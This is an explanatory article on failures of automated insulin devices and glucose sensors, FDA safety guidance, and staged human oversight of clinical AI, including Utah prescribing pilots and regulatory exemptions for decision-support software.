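In November 2025, Abbott told users of certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors to stop wearing them because they could give falsely low readings. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault as of 7 January 2026. The problem affected about 3 million sensors, according to HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths*. At the time of that article, just over 700 injuries had been reported. About 60 of them, and none of the deaths, had happened in the United States.

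Someone who trusts a falsely low reading may eat sugar they don't need, or skip or delay insulin. In an automatic system, the pump can wrongly withhold insulin without the person deciding anything. The Libre 3 Plus sensor can send readings straight to Tandem Diabetes Care's t:slim X2 pump, where the Control-IQ+ algorithm adjusts insulin every five minutes. Suppose the patient's glucose is 12 millimoles per litre, but the sensor reads 6, which is the target. The algorithm would calculate that no extra insulin is needed, and glucose would stay high. If the sensor read 4, the pump might also cut background insulin.

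The FDA gives one total for all users, so it is unknown how many of the injured people had automated delivery. The recall applied to some users of automated delivery, since the notice includes instructions for people with a connected insulin device to look in that device's manual for the sensor's serial number.

A report shows only that someone connected an injury with the sensor, not that the sensor caused it. People with diabetes can develop dangerously high glucose for other reasons, such as an infection. Other injuries may never have been reported to Abbott. The number of injuries caused by the sensors could therefore be lower or higher than 860.

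### A dose nobody expected

In August 2025, Tandem began recalling certain versions of the software for its t:slim X2 and Mobi insulin pumps. If the pump was using a Dexcom G7 sensor, Control-IQ+ might give an unexpected automatic correction dose, which could make glucose fall too low, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*, a copy of the agency's record. RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026*, another copy, lists 122,958 affected products.

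The record doesn't specify the software error, but an earlier recall record gives more detail. According to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), version 7.9 misjudged the glucose trend after a gap in the sensor data. This happened if glucose was above 255 milligrams per decilitre (about 14 millimoles per litre) at the start or end of the gap.

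An example with invented numbers shows why the trend matters. If glucose is 15 before a 30-minute gap and 12 after it, it is falling by 1 every ten minutes and could reach the target of 6 within another hour without more insulin. If the software wrongly calculated that glucose was steady or rising, the pump would add insulin while glucose was already falling. The opposite mistake would withhold insulin the patient needed. The FDA warns of both severe low and severe high glucose.

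The earlier recall covered only 63 pumps but was Class I, the FDA's most serious type, while the later one was Class II. The class depends on how likely the device is to harm a user and how serious that harm would be, so a small recall can rank above a large one.

### Insulin that never reaches the body

Insulet's Omnipod 5 is an automated insulin system with a small disposable pump, or pod, that sticks to the skin. In March 2026, Insulet warned that pods from certain lots could have a tear in their internal tubing. The tear lets some insulin leak inside the pod, even if the algorithm commands the right dose. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* lists 476 serious injuries and no deaths by 17 April 2026. The main danger is diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening condition in which the body has too little insulin to use glucose for energy.

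A leak can also distort later doses. When insulin algorithms calculate a new dose, they subtract earlier insulin that has yet to take effect. If the pump has counted 1.5 units as delivered but 1 unit leaked, the algorithm subtracts 1 unit too much. The patient misses the leaked unit and gets too little in the next dose. The FDA doesn't describe this calculation in the Omnipod 5, but any algorithm that counts commanded doses as delivered has this weakness.

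Fluid inside the pod may set off a hazard alarm. If glucose doesn't respond to extra insulin, the system may show an "Automated Delivery Restriction" alert and advise the user to look for the problem. Some leaks trigger neither, and the FDA tells users not to rely on alarms alone.

Insulet recalled more pods in May 2026, this time because of a tear in the tube just above the skin. The FDA's second *Insulin Pump Recall* notice lists 24 serious injuries by 20 May. It covers the Omnipod 5 and two other Omnipod systems, but mentions the delivery restriction alert only for the Omnipod 5 in automated mode. An algorithm that checks whether glucose is responding may therefore detect a leak that a pump following a fixed schedule would miss.

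### Corrections that stop

The iLet Bionic Pancreas, an automated insulin pump from Beta Bionics, has a fallback mode for when sensor readings are missing. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump* (2026) describes a fault in two software versions that could delay readings from a Dexcom G7 sensor. The pump would then switch to dosing without the sensor. It kept giving background insulin and any meal doses the user requested, but it did not correct high glucose, or reduce or suspend insulin when glucose was low, unless the user entered a blood glucose measurement.

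The March 2026 recall covered 1,080 pumps. The fallback mode partly worked, because the patient continued to get some insulin. However, the software could put the pump into that mode when the sensor might have been working, and users who thought the automatic corrections were still running would have had little reason to check their blood sugar with a finger prick.

### Alarms that nobody hears

Many users of diabetes devices get their alerts through a smartphone. The FDA (2025) warned in February that some users had not received or heard expected alerts. This could happen because "do not disturb" was on, the phone had put the app to sleep, or wireless earphones had changed the volume. An operating system update could also stop the app working properly. Some of the missed alerts may have contributed to serious harm, including death, according to the American Hospital Association (2025). The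 FDA advises users to check their alert settings at least once a month and after any change to the phone.

Dedicated devices can fail too. Some Dexcom receivers, which display glucose readings and sound alerts, had faulty speakers. The American College of Physicians' *Glucose monitoring receivers recalled* (2025) reports at least 56 injuries and repeats the FDA's advice that all users test the speaker whenever they charge the receiver.

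In some t:slim X2 pumps, a wiring problem in the speaker could stop insulin delivery. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* lists 59 injuries and no deaths. Users could keep wearing the pump until the error occurred, but had to keep another way to take insulin on hand. Tandem also told them to turn on notifications in its phone app as a backup for the speaker. The FDA had issued a warning about smartphone alerts five months earlier.

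### Taking over too late

A person can also respond too late to an alarm that works. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* concerns a phone app that drained the battery of the t:slim X2 pump. The app kept crashing and restarting, and its Bluetooth communication with the pump caused the drain, according to Popular Science's *FDA issues recall for diabetes app after over 200 reported injuries*. The pump gave low-power alarms before it shut down, but at least 224 people reported complications.

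Some users may have slept through the alarms or been far from a charger. Others may have expected the battery to last as long as it usually did after a warning. In August 2024, Tandem warned that batteries might still be draining after its first update to the app and released another version.

A fault can also prevent the user from operating the device. An FDA record describes another iLet fault that could leave the user stuck on one screen until the battery ran out. The pump continued to give insulin as long as the cartridge lasted, but the user could not announce a meal or change the cartridge. Even a user who understood the problem would have needed another source of insulin.

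### Limits on dose and rate

The FDA's nonbinding 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices recommends safeguards for many of these failures. For much of the detail, it refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing controllers that adjust treatment in response to measurements of the patient. Manufacturers can follow the standard or an equivalent method.

Dose limits would help most with the unexpected correction dose. In the earlier invented example, one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 3 millimoles per litre. If glucose is 6 and the pump wrongly gives one unit, glucose could fall to 3, which is dangerously low. If each automatic dose were capped at 0.3 units, glucose would fall to about 5.1.

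But a pump that repeated the mistake every five minutes could give 3.6 units in an hour without exceeding that cap, enough to lower glucose by more than 10. A cap on total insulin over time would prevent this, and the guidance suggests that the total include insulin the body has not yet responded to.

These caps do not protect a patient who gets too little insulin, as with the Libre 3 sensors and the Omnipod pods. A minimum dose would stop a false reading from cutting insulin to zero, but it would also keep insulin flowing when glucose really was low. It also cannot make up for insulin that leaks before reaching the patient.

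### Checks on the sensor

The guidance recommends designing for poor signals, missing data and slow drift in a sensor's accuracy. The device may need to detect these faults and switch to a backup sensor or a fallback mode. A sensor accurate enough for a person to read may not be accurate enough to control a pump.

A simple plausibility check might reject a drop from 10 to 3 within five minutes, because real glucose rarely falls that fast. It would miss a sensor that always reads a little low, because each reading would fit with the one before. The Libre 3 notice warns of readings that stay too low over an extended period, which are hard to detect without a separate measurement. Abbott advises using a blood glucose meter if the readings don't match the user's symptoms or expectations, which works only if the user has symptoms or some other reason to doubt the readings.

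Checks can also be too sensitive. If an insulin pump treats every late reading as a sensor failure, it will often switch to fallback mode when automatic corrections could still have helped the patient. If it waits longer, it may give insulin based on old readings. The right delay depends on how quickly the patient's condition can change, and would be much shorter for a drug that controls blood pressure during surgery than for background insulin.

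Manufacturers also have to watch for changes in components they don't make. Both the unexpected correction doses and the iLet fault occurred with a sensor from another company, and phone updates can disrupt alerts. The guidance recommends a process for finding such changes and checking that the device still meets its specifications. It also recommends instructions for users to verify every mode and safety feature after a software update.

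### Fallback modes and mode confusion

A fallback mode has to be safe for a patient whose condition the device can no longer measure properly. Insulin pumps usually fall back to a steady background dose, because stopping insulin completely can lead to ketoacidosis within hours. That dose can still be wrong for a particular night, so safety also depends on how well the person who takes over corrects it.

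Mode confusion occurs when a user thinks a device is in one mode but it is in another, for example if a user believed the iLet was still correcting glucose when it wasn't. A 2022 FDA record on Tandem pumps lists "Unexpected Open Loop" among four faults, which apparently refers to pumps leaving automatic mode when users didn't expect it.

To prevent such confusion, the guidance recommends that the display show the current mode and indicate when it changes. If a fault causes the change, the device should also show why the mode changed, how much treatment it has given, how the patient's measurements have changed and what the user can do. With a message that said only "sensor lost", the user would have to work out whether a correction dose was already on its way.

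A single "automatic" light would be misleading on a ventilator with only some of its automatic functions switched on. A separate indicator for each setting would let a nurse starting a shift see which ones need adjusting by hand.

Returning to automatic mode has its own risk. If a patient injects 4 units with a syringe after a pump fails, and the pump restarts with no record of the injection, it may give a correction dose as well. The guidance recommends that the device prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime, so that its limits on the total dose still work.

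### Alarms that detect more than a bad reading

An automatic device can also hide a problem by compensating for it. Suppose a patient's lungs are getting worse and a ventilator raises the oxygen fraction from 40 to 80 percent to keep blood oxygen at 95 percent. The blood oxygen alarm stays silent because the level is still normal. With manual settings, the level would have fallen and a nurse would have come to the bed.

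The guidance recommends showing the current and past amount of treatment, with alarms where necessary, to expose such problems. It also suggests a warning when a device has been running at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching its target. The Omnipod 5's delivery restriction alert seems to serve a similar purpose, although the FDA warns that a leak may not trigger it.

A better alarm condition does not help if the user's phone is on silent. Manufacturers can reduce the risk of a missed alarm by giving the pump its own sound and vibration, so that the phone is a second channel. After the speaker fault, Tandem planned an update with persistent vibration alerts and earlier detection of a failing speaker. The guidance recommends that manufacturers test, as part of the alarm system, any alert they rely on to control a risk.

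### A manual stop and practice in using it

A manual stop on a rehabilitation robot that is moving an arm can usually just halt the movement. But a person who depends on a ventilator or an insulin pump needs a way to stop the automatic adjustments without stopping treatment. In the earlier Tandem recall, for example, Tandem told the 63 users to turn off Control-IQ+, and their pumps then delivered insulin on the schedule already programmed into them.

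An automatic device has to be easy for authorized users to stop, but not for anyone else. Another FDA record on the iLet describes icons that still worked on the lock screen, so someone without permission could get past it and announce a meal or stop the insulin. A false meal announcement could cause severe low glucose.

The FDA's guidance states that a device should never hinder a user who needs to take over from a fallback mode. The iLet screen that locked users out failed to meet this standard, though the pump was still delivering treatment automatically. If a manufacturer's instructions depend on users noticing danger and stepping in, the FDA asks for test results showing that this adequately controls the risk.

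The guidance recommends training users to recognize each mode, leave automatic mode and notice when the device is near its limits. It suggests that trainees practise with failed alarms and rare emergencies, and experience how easy it is to stop watching a device that usually works or to trust it when it is wrong. An Omnipod user might practise with a simulated leak, in which glucose stays high after several doses, until changing the pod becomes the obvious response. A t:slim user could practise switching to injections before the battery runs out.

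Clinicians also need practice taking over from automatic devices. A nurse in the Space GlucoseControl study noticed the danger but did not enter the new reading or stop the insulin. Training has to cover acting on a suspected problem as well as recognizing it.

Training can also spread an error if the instructions are wrong. An FDA record describes a Czech guide for a Tandem pump with an instruction to make sure the infusion set was connected to the body at a step when it had to be disconnected. A patient who followed the guide could have received unintended insulin.

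### Whether approving each dose would have helped

Requiring the user or a clinician to approve every dose would have provided little protection in most of these cases.

| Case | What the person approving would have seen | Could approval have prevented harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Libre 3 sensors | A low reading and a dose that fits it | Only with a separate glucose test or telling symptoms |
| Control-IQ+ with G7 sensors | An unexpected correction dose | Possibly, if the dose looked wrong |
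| Omnipod 5 pods | A suitable dose | No, because the insulin leaks after approval |
| iLet fallback mode | No correction dose to approve | No |
| Smartphone alerts | Possibly nothing | No, and requests for approval could go unheard too |
| Drained t:slim X2 battery | Suitable doses until the pump stopped | No |

The recalls provide some evidence for this. The harm the FDA describes in the Libre 3 notice comes from people's own decisions, such as skipping insulin after a falsely low reading. They had full control over the dose but no good reason to doubt the reading. The second Omnipod recall included systems for which the FDA mentions no automated mode, and users of those systems could lose insulin through the same kind of tear.

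Requiring approval is most likely to stop a mistaken dose when the pump proposes an unexpected correction. Someone who had just seen a normal glucose reading might refuse the extra insulin. But if the pump displayed the same faulty trend that its algorithm had used, the dose would look reasonable. The person would also have to be awake, and the pump would have to wait for an answer every time, even when a correction was urgent.

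For the sensor and pod faults, an occasional finger-prick test would be more useful than reviewing the proposed dose again, because it measures glucose independently of the sensor. It can reveal that the sensor is reading low. If it confirms that glucose is high and several doses haven't lowered it, the user has a reason to change the pod. A pump could prompt the user to test when glucose fails to respond as expected, which would take far less time than approving a dose every five minutes.

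## When a device may act without approval

Approval can stop a wrong change before it reaches the patient, but it also takes up a clinician's time, delays treatment and blocks some good changes. It is worth having only if the harm it prevents is greater than these costs:

c × p × H > D + r × (1 − p) × B

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a proposed change is wrong | 0.02 |
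| H | Harm that a wrong change does | 10 |
| c | Share of wrong changes that the reviewer stops | 0.5 |
| D | Cost of delay and effort per change | 0.02 or 0.2 |
| r | Share of good changes that the reviewer refuses | 0.05 |
| B | Benefit of a good change | 1 |

H, D and B must be in the same unit, which here is the benefit of one good change. The values are illustrative and don't come from any real device.

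With these values, approval prevents 0.5 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.1 units of harm per change, while refusing good changes loses 0.05 × 0.98 × 1 = 0.049. If a nurse is already at the bedside, D might be 0.02. The total loss is then 0.069, and approval is worth having. If each change has to wait an hour for someone to come, D might be 0.2. The total loss rises to 0.249, and it would be better to let the device act alone. The harm prevented equals the total loss when D is about 0.05.

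If a wrong change did 100 units of harm, approval would be worth the longer wait. For each kind of change, a hospital should therefore compare the harm of a wrong change with the harm of waiting. A pump that can safely adjust background insulin without approval may still need approval for large doses.

A hospital can time how long its staff take to respond, but p and c are much harder to measure, because that requires an independent way to tell which changes were wrong, and serious errors may be too rare to give a reliable estimate. H also requires a value judgement, such as how many hours of high glucose are as bad as one severe low.

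The doctors on the simulated sepsis ward stopped 83 percent of unsafe doses and 29 percent of safe ones. If c is 0.83 and r is 0.29, approval prevents 0.166 units of harm but loses 0.284 through refusals of safe doses, so it isn't worth having even if it takes no time. This calculation counts every refusal of a safe dose as a full loss, though. If the doctor's own dose was nearly as good, B might be only 0.1, and approval would be worth having as long as D was below about 0.14.

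### What an approval record leaves out

The injury rate under clinician approval doesn't show how many injuries a device would cause if it acted alone, because nobody knows what the refused changes would have done. Suppose clinicians apply 92 of a device's 100 recommended changes and refuse the other 8, and one of the applied changes injures a patient. Automatic use could have caused anywhere from one injury, if all eight refused changes were harmless, to nine, if each would have injured a patient. Good reviewers make this problem worse because they refuse the dangerous changes, which makes the algorithm look safer than it is.

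Following up on refused changes can sometimes narrow the range. Suppose a nurse refuses one unit of insulin that would have lowered the patient's glucose by 3 millimoles per litre. If glucose settles at 5 without the insulin, the dose would have brought it down to about 2, which is dangerously low. If glucose stays at 11, the dose would probably have been safe.

A pilot in Utah has recorded how often physicians agree with an AI system's recommendations. Doctronic, a health technology company, has a chatbot that renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. It can't change the treatment plan, so its task is simpler than a ventilator's, but the company plans to move from physician approval to automatic renewal. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and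 passed the other 28 percent to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest.

Out of 1,000 requests, that would be 720 recommended renewals, including about 65 that the physician was not ready to approve. An automatic version would have sent all 65 to a pharmacy. In an update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that Doctronic's analyses rated the disagreements as "minor-to-moderate risk" at most. These ratings are useful, but they are judgements about what might have happened. The lack of incidents is weak evidence for automation because physicians were checking every renewal.

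Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that Doctronic's own physicians did the review and that the sample was small. Utah has since started an independent review.

Sending only the doubtful cases to a physician would save time. The physicians judged 31 percent of the system's referrals overly cautious, and the state welcomed that caution in a new system. But the system had treated all 65 renewals in the example as routine. Referring doubtful cases protects patients only from problems that the software can detect.

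### No harm in 300 cases

A record with no injuries can also be less reassuring than it looks. *Missing data as data* describes the rule of three, which it credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If an event doesn't happen in n cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate runs from 0 to 3/n. After 300 recommendations without harm, the true rate of harm could still be close to 1 percent. If it were exactly 1 percent, the chance of 300 harmless recommendations in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other confidence levels. At 99 percent confidence, the upper limit is about 4.6/n, or 1.5 percent after 300 cases without harm.

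An error rate of 1 percent might be acceptable for a program that recommends one exercise a week, if a bad exercise does little harm. For an insulin pump that acts every five minutes, the same rate would mean about three harmful decisions a day. To be 95 percent confident that the pump makes fewer than one harmful decision a year, the manufacturer would need about 315,000 decisions without harm, or three years of continuous use.

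The rule also assumes that cases are independent. Three years with one patient wouldn't show how the pump works for anyone else, and a slipped sensor can cause the same error many times in a row. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. If a manufacturer counts only the injuries that users report, some of the 300 apparently harmless cases may have involved harm.

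### Releasing a device in stages

An approval record can't show what a device would do without a clinician's approval, so a developer can give the device more freedom in stages. Each stage needs a test for moving on and a trigger for going back. Below is an example plan, with invented limits, for a ventilator that adjusts the oxygen fraction.

| Stage | What the device does | Test for moving on | Trigger for going back |
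|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Calculates changes that nobody sees or applies | It detects faulty readings and stays within its limits | None, since it affects no treatment |
| Approval | Recommends each change to a nurse | Independent reviewers find no serious danger in the refused changes | Refusals double within a month |
| Narrow automatic | Adjusts oxygen between 30 and 50 percent and otherwise asks | Low blood oxygen is no more common than with approval, in a randomized comparison | A change seriously harms a patient |
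| Wide automatic | Adjusts oxygen between 30 and 80 percent | Regular checks continue | A change seriously harms a patient, or a new sensor or software version arrives |

The narrow automatic stage provides the first direct evidence of how the device performs without approval, and its limits reduce the harm an error can do. The developer should set the tests and triggers beforehand, because people who are used to a device may easily explain away a bad month. The hospital also needs enough staff to return to approval, and it may not have them if it has cut the jobs of the nurses who used to approve adjustments.

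There is little published evidence on how hospitals do this in practice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many calls for clear ownership, feedback and rules for retiring AI models, but few studies of how organizations monitor, adapt or retire them.

### Shadow mode

*The silent trial* shows why it helps to run a model at first without letting it affect anyone's care. The researchers had built a model to detect infants with obstructive hydronephrosis, in which a blockage makes urine build up in a kidney. In earlier tests, the model had an AUC of 0.90, meaning it would score an infant with the condition higher than one without it 90 percent of the time. When the researchers ran it silently on new patients, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance.

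The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two separate sets of silent data. Clinicians never saw the failing model's predictions, so the failure could not affect their decisions.

Shadow mode can also help a hospital choose a system's settings. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a system in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) that first ran in shadow mode. The results informed its settings and its safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends stress-testing a system on difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants, before the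 next stage. A similar test for a ventilator might simulate an oximeter that has slipped out of place.

Success at one hospital may not carry over to another with different patients and equipment. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) identifies a lack of local evidence of performance and safety as a major gap. Silent trials also vary widely, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that researchers have no clear guidelines for running them.

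Shadow mode also can't show how a patient would have responded to the algorithm's treatment, such as its ventilator settings, because the patient receives the clinician's treatment instead. A silent diagnosis, by contrast, can be checked against a later test. Shadow mode can still reveal how often readings are missing, how often the algorithm reaches a limit, and whether its predictions come true for the settings clinicians chose.

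*AI as an intervention* also recommends off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate how patients would have done if an algorithm had made the decisions. These estimates are least reliable when the algorithm chooses treatments that clinicians rarely gave, because the records contain few similar cases.

### Testing the AI Clinician for unsafe doses

The AI Clinician is a program that recommends doses of fluid and blood pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Its developers trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients. Nagendran and colleagues explain that, for each four-hour block of a patient's stay, the program assigns the patient to one of 750 states and recommends a dose of each treatment for that state. During training, it gained points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost points otherwise.

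A score based only on survival doesn't identify which individual decisions are dangerous. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) therefore worked with clinical experts to define four kinds of unsafe decision. They then checked the records to see how often clinicians had made such decisions.

| Patient's condition | Decision counted as unsafe | How often clinicians made it |
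|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No blood pressure drug and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | The highest dose of a blood pressure drug | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | The highest dose of fluid | 37.4% |

Some of these rates are so high that the definitions probably include many reasonable decisions. Clinicians most often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were less ill, and may have judged that treatment could wait. Some dying patients may also have remained in the data despite the researchers' efforts to exclude them.

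Clinicians made one of the four unsafe decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 points in the records. The original AI Clinician would have made one at 20,079. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty of 30 for each unsafe decision, which reduced the number to 18,929, 12 percent fewer than the clinicians made.

This method is useful because it tests for specific dangers that an average score could hide. But the improvement is modest, and the count comes from the records used for training, so the retrained program might do worse with new patients. Festor and colleagues also didn't assess how the unsafe decisions affected patients or test the program in a hospital.

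Even the retrained program made unsafe recommendations about 1.9 percent of the time. A penalty makes the algorithm less likely to choose an unsafe decision but doesn't rule it out, so an automatic version would also need firm limits. A limit could easily block the highest dose of a blood pressure drug when pressure is already high. Preventing undertreatment is harder, because the device would have to select a dose or call a clinician.

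*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, concludes that most of the evidence on AI for fluid treatment still comes from past records. It considers advisory systems appropriate for now but calls for stronger evidence before these programs run unsupervised.

### From full review to spot checks

Utah's pilots show how a staged release can work outside a research study. In Doctronic's first phase, a physician approves every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews each one soon afterwards, and in the third, physicians check a random sample. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes these phases. It replies to 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board, who had asked for an immediate suspension. The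 state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. This reasonably addressed the safety of current patients, but the board members were also worried about what would happen once physicians stopped reviewing every renewal.

The reply requires "consistent safety" before the next phase without giving a number. In January 2026, *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. If none of the 250 were harmful, the rule of three would still allow a rate of harmful prescriptions of up to 1.2 percent. The article also mentions Doctronic's claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent care cases. Urgent care is a different task, so the claim can't replace a test on renewals.

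A second Utah pilot lets an app from Nolla Health prescribe acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician will check every prescription for the first 100 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. The app will then prescribe for another 400 patients without waiting for approval, and a physician will review those prescriptions weekly. After that, the physician will check at least 10 percent of prescriptions once a month.

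A 10 percent sample can miss a rare problem. If the app wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 were harmful, the sample would have about a one in three chance of including none of them. Even if the physician found one, patients might have been using the wrong cream for weeks. That delay may be acceptable for acne, but a blood pressure drug in intensive care would need much faster checks.

A company's own staff may also be inclined to think its product is ready for the next stage. In the Nolla pilot, a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state is also bringing in outside evaluators.

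The state can modify or cancel these pilots, and it has already removed two drugs from Doctronic's list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits Nolla's permission to the uses in its proposal and to 12 months from launch. If the permission isn't renewed, automatic prescribing has to stop.

### Changes that are easy to undo

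The harm from a wrong change depends partly on how quickly someone can undo it. A ventilator that has lowered the oxygen fraction too far can raise it again within minutes, and a hand robot can make the next block of exercise easier, but insulin keeps working long after a pump delivers it. It therefore makes sense to automate easily reversed changes first, provided that a person or device will detect any errors.

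The direction of the change can matter too. A robot might be allowed to reduce its force at once but need approval to increase it. This rule wouldn't work as well for insulin, because too much can cause low glucose within hours and too little can lead to ketoacidosis.

Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, defends automatic prescribing by arguing that acne creams carry little risk. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. H is therefore small, which is a good reason to start with acne. But low risk doesn't show that the app chooses the right cream, so it gives little support for using similar software with riskier drugs.

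### Patients' preferences and home use

Patients may put different values on the same harm. For someone who has had a frightening episode of low glucose, H might be 30 instead of 10. In the first example, approval would then be worth having even when D is 0.2. Another patient might find it unbearable to wake up and approve doses, which would make D much larger. A clinic could offer both patients the same pump with different approval settings.

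In Doctronic's pilot, patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician's review at any time. That option is useful only if patients understand what the software does. *The silent trial* found that patients lacked knowledge about how the model would be used in their care, and the researchers took this into account when they designed the model's display.

Home use changes most of the numbers in the comparison. A patient may put a sensor on badly, which raises p, and nobody may be there to help if a change goes wrong, which raises H. But approval also takes longer if a therapist has to give it remotely, which raises D. Because of these differences, a good approval record in the clinic isn't enough to justify dropping approval at home, as Gesture Therapy's developers propose.

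In another Utah pilot, software from the company Expect Fitness uses a questionnaire to assign diagnosis codes to women with pelvic floor problems, such as incontinence after childbirth, and then drafts home exercise plans. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that physical therapists will review the plans in the initial phase. HealthDay adds that the company needs written approval from regulators before it can reduce human oversight.

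The value of this review will depend on what the therapists can see. If a patient misunderstands a question and the therapist sees only the patient's answers, the therapist may not notice that the plan is wrong. A short video call or an examination could reveal the mistake, but would take longer. Once the exercises begin, the patient knows things the therapist doesn't, such as whether a movement hurts, so the software could let the patient make an exercise easier immediately. Harder exercises could require approval from the therapist, who is more likely to notice if the patient is doing them incorrectly.

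## What regulators require of each arrangement

Utah's pilots depend on agreements with one state, but a developer that wants to sell a dosing algorithm across the United States or the European Union has to follow general rules for medical devices. For example, an algorithm might read a continuous glucose sensor and calculate insulin doses for hospital patients. In the advisory version, a nurse sees the dose and decides whether to set the pump. In the automatic version, the software sets the pump itself.

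### The American exemption for decision support

US law normally treats software for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, which the FDA regulates. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exemption. The guidance isn't binding, but its four criteria come from the statute, and software must meet all of them:

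1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from a measuring system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health care professional's decisions or gives that professional recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

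The advisory version fails the first criterion. The FDA counts repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, whereas a single laboratory glucose result is medical information. In one FDA example, software that checks such readings every 30 minutes and warns a clinician about possible low glucose is a device, even though the clinician decides what to do. Beacon, which analyses every breath, would fail for the same reason.

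The automatic version also processes the sensor's readings, but it sends a command to a pump instead of sending a professional a recommendation to review.

An advisory program is more likely to be exempt if it uses only occasional test results. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous measurements, and its examples show roughly where exemption ends. Software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluid can be exempt. Software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings is a device, and so is software that uses a series of heart-damage tests over 24 hours. iNCDSS, which uses several finger-prick readings a day, would fall somewhere between these examples.

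The same distinction applies to rehabilitation. One exempt example lists follow-up options based on a lung patient's average daily steps. A program that suggested exercises from weekly scores might also be exempt, but the Gesture Therapy planner analyses a stream of movement samples, so it would probably count as a device.

Under the FDA's guidance, physical and occupational therapists count as health care professionals, but patients and relatives do not. Software that advises patients is therefore a device. The FDA's example is a program that calculates a mealtime insulin dose for someone with diabetes. Such a program is not exempt even if the patient carefully checks and approves each dose at home.

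Software that meets the four criteria can still be regulated as a device. The statute doesn't exempt software in the highest-risk device class, and the government can bring other software back under device rules if it is reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health.

### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device, while software that gave a list of options could be exempt. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics thought this forced developers to invent choices where clinical guidelines pointed to a single best option. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that some critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, believed the FDA had imposed conditions that weren't in the statute.

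The FDA revised its position on 6 January 2026. Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third criterion, but the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against it if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate".

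A definition matters for insulin dosing, for example, because physicians often disagree about the dose. If one would give 10 units and another 12, a developer would have difficulty claiming that 12 is the only appropriate dose. Showing a range of doses would fit the exemption more easily, but it might not improve treatment. In Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis experiment, physicians did no better with several options than with one.

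Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA can withdraw this leniency because it has promised only not to enforce the rules. They also found it unusual that the agency made such substantial changes without asking for public comment. The change doesn't help the advisory insulin program, because the program analyses sensor readings.

The FDA moved its discussion of automation and urgency from the third criterion to the fourth. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the discussion was removed, which is true only of the third criterion. The agency reasons that a clinician in a hurry has too little time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias grows under time pressure. A corrected version on 29 January deleted leftover references to urgency from the section on the third criterion. Software must meet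 all four criteria, so urgent advice remains outside the exemption.

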